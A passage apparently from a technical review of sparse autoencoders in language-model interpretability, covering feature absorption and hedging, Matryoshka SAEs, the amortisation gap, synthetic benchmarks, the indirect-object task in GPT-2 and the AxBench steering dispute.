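The main reply to the absorption result is the Matryoshka SAE, whose nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the activation without using later latents. If the A latent comes first in the worked example, the loss also includes the error from reconstructing with that latent alone. On inputs with both features, the true A latent leaves out only B, for a squared error of 1. The absorbing A latent is off, so it leaves out both features, for a squared error of 2. These inputs are 10% of the total, so the extra terms are 0.1 and 0.2, and the true dictionary has the lower loss of the two unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.63 (with the penalty applied at both sizes).

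The gain carries over to a language model. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 and explained 70% of the variance, compared with 0.49 and 72% for BatchTopK. They used the same data order and hyperparameters for both designs, and tuning is unlikely to explain such a large drop in absorption. The slightly worse reconstruction also fits the argument, since absorption lets an SAE reconstruct more with the same number of active latents.

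The absorption proof therefore shows a limit of one kind of objective applied to hierarchical features, not of SAEs in general. Even so, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training leaves some SAE faults in place and can make one of them, feature hedging, worse.

### Feature hedging

An SAE with fewer latents than there are features has to leave some features out. Ideally each latent would still represent one feature cleanly, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that if features are correlated, a latent also picks up a little of the features that have no latent of their own.

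The reconstruction term is the cause here. A and B are as before, but the SAE has only one latent and no bias. If the latent's direction is exactly A, the expected squared error is 0.1, because the reconstruction omits B on the 10% of inputs where B is active. The best direction is about $0.96A + 0.29B$, which reconstructs both features imperfectly but lowers the error to 0.070. Adding a sparsity penalty of 0.1 barely changes this direction.

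In the toy experiments of Chanin and colleagues, a stronger penalty eliminated hedging for some features that were positively correlated but not hierarchical. It didn't eliminate hedging for hierarchical features or for negatively correlated ones, where the latent picks up a negative amount of the missing feature. Giving the SAE a latent for every feature removed hedging between correlated features that weren't hierarchical. With hierarchical features, however, widening the SAE replaces hedging with absorption, and narrowing it does the reverse.

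To measure hedging in language models, they trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained for another 250 million. If the old latents had been carrying pieces of missing features, they should lose those pieces once the new latents learn the features. They compared the change in the old latents with the change in an SAE trained equally long without new latents, and subtracted the overlap expected with random directions. In one SAE, a new latent for CSS links in HTML took its largest share from a latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly to make such links. Hedging fell steeply as SAEs got wider but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the widest they tried. The small amount measured at that width is weaker evidence of hedging than the trend, because ordinary drift in trained directions may overlap more with other trained directions than with random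 ones.

Zhang and colleagues describe hedging as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions, and they rule it out for their SAEs because the two directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.94. *Feature Hedging*, however, attributes that mismatch to absorption and describes hedging as changing both directions in the same way. The high similarity therefore doesn't rule out hedging.

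Matryoshka SAEs are prone to hedging because their inner groups are in effect narrow SAEs. In the two-latent example, tilting the first latent from $A$ to a direction proportional to $A + 0.14B$ lowers the summed reconstruction error from 0.100 to about 0.085 and slightly lowers the L1. The new objective is lower for the true dictionary than for the absorbing one, but the true dictionary still does not minimize it.

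Chanin and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE less weight. Absorption gives a general latent a negative amount of the specific feature and hedging gives it a positive amount, so the two can partly cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inwards outperformed both standard SAEs and equally weighted Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench metrics, including sparse probing. Part of the original method's shortfall therefore came from poorly tuned weights. They also show that one weight can't always balance every pair of features, so some error would remain after tuning.

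### What a one-pass encoder cannot recover

An SAE can assign the wrong activations even if its dictionary is perfect. Its encoder computes all the latents in one pass, whereas sparse coding, an older technique, searches for the best activations separately for each input. The accuracy lost by using the one-pass encoder is called the amortisation gap.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this gap can't be zero when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once. The proof is short, and three features in two dimensions are enough to follow it:

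1. Feed in each feature alone at strength 1. The encoder's linear part must give 1 for that feature's own latent and zero or less for the others, so that the ReLU removes them.
2. Feed in two features together. The linear part now gives the sum of its two earlier outputs, and each of the two latents must still be exactly 1. So each feature must contribute exactly zero to the other's latent, because a negative amount would pull it below 1.
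3. Repeat this for every pair. The outputs for the three single features now form a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which has rank three.
4. The encoder reads these outputs from a two-dimensional activation, so the table's rank can be at most two, which is a contradiction.

The argument leaves out biases, though O'Neill and colleagues state that it extends to them. It applies to a one-pass encoder that must recover every allowed combination of features exactly. It doesn't establish how often an SAE will be wrong on typical inputs, and in earlier results they cite, one-pass encoders recovered most randomly drawn combinations. The rank argument doesn't apply to an encoder that has more layers or refines its answer step by step, and such an encoder can keep the same decoder.

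Poor tuning may still account for part of a measured gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap vanishes only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough. O'Neill and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment shows how hard it is to separate the effects of expressiveness and training. An encoder with one hidden layer produced latents with a median interpretability score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for both an ordinary SAE and sparse coding. If accurate inference were all that mattered, sparse coding should have done well, and O'Neill and colleagues think its low score probably reflects suboptimal training. They cannot yet explain why the richer encoder outscored the SAE.

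A better encoder would not fix absorption. If the dictionary contains a direction for "A and B together", even an exact search for the sparsest activations will use that one latent instead of two.

### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's objective also may not single out one dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed and matched their latents one to one. They counted a latent as shared if it met the same strict criterion that Ghosh and colleagues used. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and after nine seeds about 35% of latents had still appeared in only one SAE. Many of those latents had clear interpretations, so a single run had missed features that a person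 would recognise.

The overlap can exceed these percentages. It rose with longer training, as in Liu's experiments, and fell with more latents. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK ones. But the study does refute the idea that one SAE, trained in the usual way, finds all of a model's features.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the loss having many local optima. Comparing the losses of SAEs trained from different seeds can distinguish two cases. If one SAE has a clearly lower loss than another, the higher-loss SAE got stuck in training, and better optimisation could help. If very different dictionaries have the same loss, the objective gives no basis for choosing between them, and a further requirement would be needed. In practice the losses may be too close to distinguish these cases, since rarely active latents contribute little to them.

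Agreement wouldn't prove that the dictionary is right, either. In the absorption example every seed could converge on the absorbing dictionary.

At least one kind of non-uniqueness affects many methods besides SAEs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states in its account of dictionary learning that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data without further assumptions. Suppose A and B always appear together in equal amounts. The data then contain only multiples of $A + B$, and any other two directions with the same sum would have produced identical data. No encoder, penalty or quantity of similar data can determine which pair is correct, but new inputs in which A and B vary separately could.

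### How broadly to define the method

One can respond to each of these results by changing whatever the proof holds fixed. Matryoshka training changes the objective, the rank argument doesn't apply to a deeper encoder, and Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled text to choose latents. These changes are reasonable, but they also change what "SAE" means. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the faults they studied are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" rather than fundamental limits. This doesn't contradict the absorption proof, because the proof concerns the ordinary objective and their conclusion concerns SAEs as a broader class.

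Some claims about the broader class are impossible to refute, because permitting more settings can never worsen the best result a method can achieve. If any loss, encoder and source of labels is allowed, then a network with one latent trained on labelled examples also counts as an SAE. That network is a linear probe, so the claim that SAEs can do as well as probes becomes true by definition. Similarly, no number of failed variants can refute the claim that some future variant will fix a given fault. Critics can make the opposite mistake by proving something about the L1 penalty and presenting it as a limit on sparse dictionaries in general.

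The claim that a fault can be fixed becomes testable once the person making it states in advance which objectives, encoders and data are allowed. Researchers should then run the new variant on the old tests as well as the one it was designed to pass, because a Matryoshka SAE judged only on absorption would look better than it is.

One sensible boundary is to include only methods that learn from activations without labels. This includes Matryoshka SAEs, deeper encoders, and Jørgensen and Hansen's SAEs, but not their method of choosing latents. One limit remains even under the broadest version of this boundary, because no method within it can distinguish features that always occur together in the data.

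## Tests where the right answer is known

Researchers who generate activations themselves know every feature in them, so they can count how many an SAE recovers. They usually follow the superposition account and make each activation a sum of a few feature directions. SAEs should do well on such data because they are designed to decompose activations of this form. If an SAE fails, the reason can't be that the concept was missing from the activations. The cause may still be poor training or a bad setting rather than the SAE's design, and some of these tests distinguish between these causes much better than others.

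### An L0 that is too low

The smallest of these tests, from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), is about L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built activations from five features with perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One feature, F, tended to occur together with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly.

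They then lowered the L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. The SAE moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of F. When F instead tended to be absent while the others were present, that component was negative. This is a strong test because the SAE started with the correct dictionary, so a failure to find it can't explain the result.

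The same thing happened with 50 features in 100 dimensions, where 11 features were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared losses, as in the test in the previous section. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88. The trained SAE had the lower error for much the same reason as in feature hedging, except that the low L0, rather than a narrow dictionary, forces it to leave features out.

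At an L0 of 5, a wrong dictionary scores better on the objective than the correct one, so a better optimiser would not help. This is not an intrinsic limit, because the researcher chooses the L0 and could have chosen 11.

The result also undermines the common practice of plotting reconstruction against L0 and preferring the SAE design with the higher curve. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the SAE built from the true features, so anyone relying on the plot would have rejected the correct dictionary.

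### Finding the right L0

Nobody knows how many features are active in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require the true features. Their method has four steps:

1. Train SAEs at a range of L0 values.
2. For each SAE, take a batch of $b$ activations, subtract the decoder bias, and compute the dot product of every activation with every dictionary direction.
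3. Pool these numbers, sort them from largest to smallest, and read off the one at rank $n \cdot b$, where $n$ is well above any plausible L0.
4. Look for the L0 at which this number is lowest.

If each latent represents one feature, its direction should have a dot product near zero with any activation that lacks the feature. Each activation contains only a few features, so the value at rank $n \cdot b$ should be small. A latent that mixes many features has a sizeable product with any activation containing one of them, which raises the score. On the 50-feature data, the score was lowest at an L0 of 11 for both $n = 12$ and $n = 18$.

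They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama curve had a clear minimum. At layer 5 of Gemma, the score fell steeply as L0 rose and then stayed almost flat. Its lowest point was somewhere in the flat part, so they used the bend in the curve instead. In both models the bend was at an L0 of about 200. Probes restricted to a few latents also did best near that L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks.

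A single L0 may not suit every latent. At layer 12 of Gemma, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this is why JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, degraded less than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. The evidence for "most" is thin, because it comes from what they call a "cursory search" of Neuronpedia, a website that hosts public SAEs, where values below 100 were very common. The figure of about 200 comes from three layers of two small models, and the right value could well differ for other models or dictionary widths. The agreement with probing accuracy is better support, since the projection score doesn't use the probing labels. That agreement is a good reason to ask whether a study in which SAEs failed had tried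 an L0 near 200, but it can't establish that any particular released SAE has the wrong L0.

### One design recovers everything and another almost nothing

The features in those experiments were perpendicular, and there were fewer of them than dimensions, so there was no superposition to undo. Korznikov and colleagues instead tested SAEs on data with a great deal of superposition and no correlations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both the width and the L0 were correct. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

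In one version of the data, every feature was active on one input in 160 (0.625%). In the other, which the researchers consider more realistic, the frequencies had a long tail, ranging from about one input in 16 to about one in 316,000.

| SAE design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 9% (297 features) |
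| JumpReLU | 0.1% (3 features) | 7% (225 features) |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% (1 feature) | 7–9% |

In the February 2026 version of the paper, the TopK result in the first row appeared only in an appendix. Korznikov and colleagues wrote in the abstract that SAEs recover only 9% of true features, and in the main text called the failure "a fundamental limitation of current SAE approaches". In a later version, they wrote that three of the four designs recover 7–9%, and that their findings criticise evaluation methods and are not a verdict against SAEs. The later wording fits the table much better, because one design's near-perfect score is enough to refute a claim about SAEs in general, at least on the equal-frequency data.

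In the February appendix they suggested that TopK's success was an artefact of the simple data. Their reason was that on real activations, TopK SAEs with some parts frozen at random values scored about as well as fully trained ones. That result may reflect the benchmarks used for real activations, but it doesn't explain why TopK found nearly all the features in the artificial data while BatchTopK found three.

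### Limits or optimisation faults?

The 9% figure makes the long-tailed result look worse than it is. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent, and under the frequencies used, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 60% of all feature activations. The most frequent 43% account for about 99%. The features that TopK missed therefore mostly occur on fewer than one input in 1,000. Whether an SAE had a fair chance of learning them depends on how many samples it saw, which Korznikov and colleagues don't report for the synthetic runs. More data might raise all the figures in the right-hand column.

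Rare features can't account for the equal-frequency result, where BatchTopK explained 67% of the variance with a dictionary that barely resembled the true one. TopK learned the features' directions from the same data, with the same width, L0 and kind of one-pass encoder, so the activations must contain enough information to identify the features.

BatchTopK differs in that it applies the limit of 20 across a batch instead of to each input. There is no obvious reason why this would make the true dictionary a poor solution. The number of active features in these data varies, usually between about 15 and 25, so if anything the batch rule suits them better. More likely, BatchTopK got stuck during training. Matryoshka's failure adds little independent evidence, since the Matryoshka SAE in this experiment was built on BatchTopK.

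One could test why BatchTopK failed by copying the trained TopK weights into a BatchTopK SAE and continuing to train, much as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did when they started from the correct dictionary. If the SAE stayed near those weights, the original failure was one of optimisation, whereas drifting away would implicate the objective. Korznikov and colleagues report no such run, and they give no learning rate or number of seeds for these experiments, so readers can't judge how hard they tried to make the three failing designs work.

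They argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features, unlike theirs, are not independent. Their own results count against this, since BatchTopK recovered 3 features when all were equally frequent and 297 with the unequal frequencies they regard as more realistic. Perhaps an SAE can learn common features early in training and build on them, whereas when all features are equally common, none is easier to learn first.

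The data are also unusually noisy. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, so twenty active features together can shift the reading for an absent feature by about 0.45 in either direction. A present feature has a reading of about 1, and with more than 3,000 absent features, some 40 will look that strong by chance. Even an SAE with the perfect dictionary would often activate the wrong latents. By the same rough calculation, 160 equally strong features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B would shift the reading by about 0.26 and cause far fewer errors, so the toy problem may be harder than the real one in this respect.

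### A larger artificial benchmark

In 2026 the two researchers behind the L0 experiments released *SynthSAEBench*, a standard artificial dataset with superposition, correlation and hierarchy all present at once. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A script produces each activation as follows:

1. It draws which features are active. Their frequencies follow a power law from 40% down to 0.05%, and weak random correlations link them.
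2. It gives each active feature a strength.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature lower in a tree can be active only if its parent is, only one child of each parent can be active at a time, and the child's strength depends on the parent's.
4. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength, adds the results together, and adds a fixed offset.

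On average 34 features are active. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Training on 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. This is fast enough for researchers to do the repeated runs that usually take too much compute on language models. The original experiments used five seeds at each L0 from 15 to 45.

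Two scores measure how well the latents match the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity between latents and features, paired one to one to give the best total match. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best, and is high only if the latent fires on most inputs with the feature and few without it.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, with an F1 of about 0.88 at their best L0, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were close to each other. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time by taking the one that best fits whatever is still unexplained, had the best reconstruction but poor scores for the latents themselves.

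That last result is relevant to the amortisation gap because Matching Pursuit works step by step, so the proof about one-pass encoders doesn't apply to it. When *SynthSAEBench* increased the overlap between features by putting them in fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved, but its latents matched the true features less well. It apparently used its extra freedom to fit the overlap. Avoiding the limit on one-pass encoders therefore doesn't guarantee better features, at least when the reconstruction loss also trains the dictionary.

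No SAE came close to ordinary probes. Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features reached an average F1 of 0.974, and the paper presents the gap to 0.88 as a limitation of current SAE designs. Some of the gap may instead come from under-tuning. For each probe, the researchers tried 499 decision thresholds and kept the one with the best F1 on validation data, but they counted a latent as active whenever its activation was above zero. A higher threshold could improve the F1 of a latent that fires weakly on many wrong inputs. The two averages also cover different sets of features. Tuning a threshold for each latent would take little compute and would show how much of the gap remains, though the SAE would then be using labels too.

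### Two teams, one benchmark

Korznikov and colleagues later ran their four designs on this benchmark with the hyperparameters from their own synthetic experiment. They reported mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which scores each feature by its closest match, even if several features share the same match.

| SAE design | MMCS, L0 of 20 | MMCS, L0 of 100 | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 |
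|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

Matryoshka SAEs ranked first on latent quality in the original experiments and last in these. Since both teams used the same data generator, the reversal must come from the scoring or from how they built and trained the SAEs.

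MCC and MMCS scores are not on the same scale, because only MCC requires a one-to-one pairing. The dictionary widths may also differ. With 4,096 latents, an average over all 16,384 features could not get near TopK's 0.825, because one direction can't lie close to four nearly perpendicular ones. Korznikov and colleagues must have used a wider dictionary or averaged over something other than the full feature set.

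The other possible cause is training. *SynthSAEBench* adjusted the JumpReLU settings to suit artificial data and, as described earlier, adapted the auxiliary loss to Matryoshka SAEs. The first nested group in its Matryoshka SAEs held 128 of the 4,096 latents. In the toy experiments of Korznikov and colleagues, the first group held half of the dictionary, which leaves much less room for a hierarchy. They also used L0 values of 20 and 100, neither of which is close to the true average of 34. All four designs did better at 100, which agrees with the finding that too low an L0 does more harm than too high a one.

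The explained variance in the table is further evidence that BatchTopK had an optimisation problem. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance and TopK explained 90%. A BatchTopK SAE with TopK's weights would keep the largest activations anywhere in the batch, so it should reconstruct about as well as TopK. If so, BatchTopK's training missed a solution that was much better by its own objective. This argument depends on an untested expectation about the batch rule, but testing it would take only minutes.

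The comparison is incomplete because the original experiments left out plain TopK. That design did best for one team but has no score under the other team's better-documented settings.

### A known task in a real model

Artificial activations may lack something that matters in real ones. Makelov and colleagues, whose work on task-specific SAEs came up earlier, partly avoided this problem by studying GPT-2 Small, a small language model from OpenAI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. Earlier researchers had worked out in detail which parts of the model do this. The facts about the prompt that matter are the name of the indirect object, the name of the subject, and which name comes first.

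Makelov and colleagues used this knowledge to build a dictionary by hand, or rather by averaging. For each possible value of each fact, they took the mean activation over prompts with that value and subtracted the mean over all prompts:

$$v_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\,a \mid \text{indirect object is Mary}\,] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

An activation is then roughly the overall mean plus three such vectors. To make the model act as if the prompt had mentioned Mike instead of Mary, one subtracts $v_{\text{Mary}}$ and adds $v_{\text{Mike}}$. These edits worked nearly as well as inserting the activation from a prompt that did mention Mike. The supervised vectors may not be the model's "true" features, but they are known to work for these edits, so they are a standard for judging the SAE.

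To make an edit with the SAE, the researchers removed some latents active on the original prompt and added some active on the changed prompt. They edited several attention heads (components that move information between tokens) at once, because editing one head often has little effect. In the first experiments, SAE edits fell well short of the supervised ones. The researchers had trained ordinary SAEs in a straightforward way and chosen among them somewhat informally, based on sparsity and how well the reconstruction preserved the model's preference for the right name.

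They later wrote that this strategy "was unfair to SAEs", and one of them reran the comparison. He added two rounds of resampling, each followed by a learning-rate warm-up, and decayed the learning rate at the end. At each of about 50 places in the model, he trained SAEs with four different L1 penalties and saved 14 checkpoints of each, which gave 56 candidates per place for a given design. He kept the candidate whose edited activations came closest to those from the changed prompt.

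The best SAEs now nearly matched the supervised features, even when an edit could exchange only two latents. These were gated SAEs, a design from Rajamanoharan and colleagues in which one part of the encoder determines whether a latent fires and another determines how strongly. Ordinary SAEs with the same training and search still did much worse, so the design mattered as well as the settings. Because the training recipe and the search changed together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

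The search depended on already knowing the answer, because it measured how close each edit came to the activation from the changed prompt, and making that prompt requires knowing which fact to change. A researcher looking for unknown features has neither that activation nor that knowledge. The SAEs had also trained only on prompts for this task, and their edits could use different latents for different prompts, while the supervised edit for a given name was always the same. The re-run is therefore good evidence that SAEs of this kind can contain latents suited to the task, and that the SAEs in the first result were badly under-tuned. It is much weaker evidence that somebody without the answer would pick those SAEs out of the 56. Choosing latents by how well they detected the fact, instead of by how close they brought the activation to its target, made the edits noticeably worse.

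A follow-up with TopK SAEs partly answers the objection to the search. The researchers fixed the L0 at 3, used only the final checkpoint, and still got better results than with gated SAEs in most comparisons. But they chose 3 because they believed the task involves three features. This hint helps much less than a search over 56 candidates, though an ordinary user still wouldn't have it.

### From a failed test to a claim about the method

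*SynthSAEBench* is meant as a lower-bound test. On this view, a design that fails when the features really are directions has little hope on a language model, where they may not be. In terms of ceilings and shortfalls, the argument needs

$$C_{\text{real}} \le C_{\text{test}} = S_{\text{test}} + T_{\text{test}},$$

together with a shortfall $T_{\text{test}}$ small enough to ignore.

The inequality holds only if real activations are at least as hard as the artificial ones for the design being tested. Linear features make the benchmark easier, but other choices may make it harder. The benchmark's paper estimates that the artificial features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, and that models with longer activation vectors should have less overlap even with trillions of features. A failure caused by overlap might therefore shrink in a larger model.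 The paper also acknowledges that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, so these settings are guesses. The best evidence for them is that the benchmark reproduces several patterns from real SAEs, including the good latents and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. This makes the benchmark a useful guide to which designs to try next, though not strictly a bound.

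The shortfall is the more common problem. It is large for an SAE with an L0 of 5 on data with 11 active features, and it was large for the first SAEs on the indirect-object task. A failed run can support a claim about a design's ceiling only if the researchers have looked for better settings, or have started training from the correct dictionary and seen the SAE move away from it. The second check requires a known answer, which these tests have, and it takes little effort, so researchers have little excuse for omitting it.

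Some conclusions don't depend on how well a method was tuned. One BatchTopK SAE, for example, explained 67% of the variance with only three correct features out of 3,200. This is strong evidence against treating good reconstruction as a sign that an SAE has found the right features, as many researchers have done. One counterexample is enough, even if better training would have fixed it. The result is only weak evidence against BatchTopK, because a better-trained one might have found the right features.

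## Steering benchmarks: the dispute over AxBench

Artificial data can show whether an SAE finds the right features, but many people wanted to use SAEs for steering, a more practical goal. A researcher can test steering without a list of true features by amplifying a latent and reading the model's output.

The best-known test of this kind is AxBench, from Stanford University. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used it to compare twelve ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. Prompting came first by a wide margin, and SAEs did badly. Three later papers reported much better SAE scores after choosing the latents differently. The most recent is the partial rebuttal by Jørgensen and Hansen.

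### How AxBench scores a method

Each task starts from a short description of a concept, such as "references to academic papers and their formatting". There are 500 descriptions for each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of the larger Gemma-2-9B, both in versions trained to follow instructions. For every concept, the model answers ten instructions from a public collection while the method under test pushes the concept into its answers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

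- The concept rating $c$ measures how well the answer incorporates the concept.
- The instruction rating $i$ measures whether the answer is on the topic of the instruction, regardless of whether it is a good answer.
- The fluency rating $f$ measures whether the text reads naturally.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}},$$

and it is zero if any rating is zero.

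Two examples from Jørgensen and Hansen show how the scoring works. They amplified a latent for alcohol and asked Gemma-2-9B how to say "good evening" in French. The model gave the right phrase and then warned against drinking too much. It was rated 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score, the harmonic mean, was $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. They then amplified a latent for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and the model described Beijing. That answer was rated 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 0, although the ordinary mean of its ratings is 1.

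An answer with no zero ratings scores at least 1, the score for three ratings of 1. SAE steering averaged 0.165 on AxBench, so at most about one in six SAE-steered answers had no zero ratings. Much of the difference between methods therefore comes from how often their answers get a zero on at least one scale.

### The published scores

For the prompting entry, GPT-4o mini wrote a prompt telling the model to work the concept into its answers. Most of the other methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. LoRA, a common low-compute fine-tuning method, trains small additions to the model's weights on the half with the concept, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations instead. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, and adds the result as a steering direction. ReFT-r1,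 which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns one direction for both detecting and steering.

| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
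| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.001 |

The paper's title claims that "even simple baselines" outperform SAEs. The evidence for this is strong for prompting, because only an enormous tuning shortfall could explain a lead of 0.73. It is much weaker for difference-in-means, which led by 0.07 on average and beat the SAE in 59% of comparisons on individual concepts, counting ties as half a win. A modest improvement in how the SAE was used could reverse that lead. SAEs also did better than some methods that had labelled examples, including the linear probe.

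### Latents, labels and strength in the SAE entry

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, where language models had written a description of each latent in Gemma Scope. To steer toward a concept, the SAE method amplified the latent that the concept had been written to describe. This seems to favor SAEs, because every concept in the test had a corresponding latent.

This setup stops favoring SAEs when a latent's description is wrong. Prompting and LoRA use only the text of the description, so a mismatch with the latent doesn't affect them. Steering with the SAE amplifies whatever the latent actually captures, and the judge then marks the answer down for lacking a concept that the latent barely represents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to concern single tokens and miss broader ideas, and attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to this.

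AxBench also tried to correct for this problem. Its entry "SAE, latent chosen with labels" uses the SAE latent that best separated the examples with the concept from those without, across 144 examples. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly. A latent that recognises a concept well may therefore be no better at making the model write about it.

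Jørgensen and Hansen mistakenly write that AxBench selected one steering strength and used it across all features. According to the original paper, Wu and colleagues tried 14 factors and chose the best one separately for each method and each concept, using five of the ten instructions to choose and the other five to score. They also multiplied the factor by the latent's own maximum activation, so two latents with the same factor could still get different strengths.

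A better complaint about strength is that five answers are too few to choose it by. If only one answer in six scores above zero, many of the 14 factors will tie at or near zero, and the choice between them is close to a guess. All the steering methods had this problem, but it matters most for those that rarely succeed, and it doesn't affect prompting, which has no strength to choose.

The rest of the set-up seems reasonable for the time. For Gemma-2-2B, Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base model because nobody had released any for the instruction-tuned model. They also compared two ways of steering with a latent. Fixing the latent at a chosen value scored 0.088 on average and adding its direction scored 0.165, so they used addition, which gave SAEs the better result.

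### Input latents and output latents

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that a latent that detects a concept can fail to produce it because different latents often handle the two tasks. They first pass each latent's direction through the model's output layer, a technique called the logit lens, to list the 20 tokens the direction most promotes. They then compute two scores from the list.

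The input score uses texts on which the latent activates strongly. In each text they note the token where the activation peaks, and the score is the share of these tokens that appear on the list. The output score takes a few more steps:

1. Give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplify the latent strongly.
2. Among the 20 listed tokens, find the one the model now ranks highest as the next token. Call its rank $r$ and its probability $p$.
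3. Compute $(1 - r/V)\,p$, where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
4. Subtract the same quantity computed without amplifying the latent.

A latent at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B has a list of variants of "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it at medium strength had no useful effect, and at high strength the model kept repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent at layer 22 has a list of words for hair, an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it made the model describe a girl's messy hair in a fluent sentence.

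Few of the latents that Arad and colleagues sampled had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were common in the first half of the model's layers, and high output scores were common in the last third. The researchers then returned to AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, dropped the latents with low output scores, and reported that SAE steering improved by a factor of two to three.

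| SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Re-run by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Re-run, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Re-run, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The factor of two to three compares the last row with the first. The strictest filter gave 1.9 times the score of the paper's own unfiltered run at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the total increase had appeared before any filtering.

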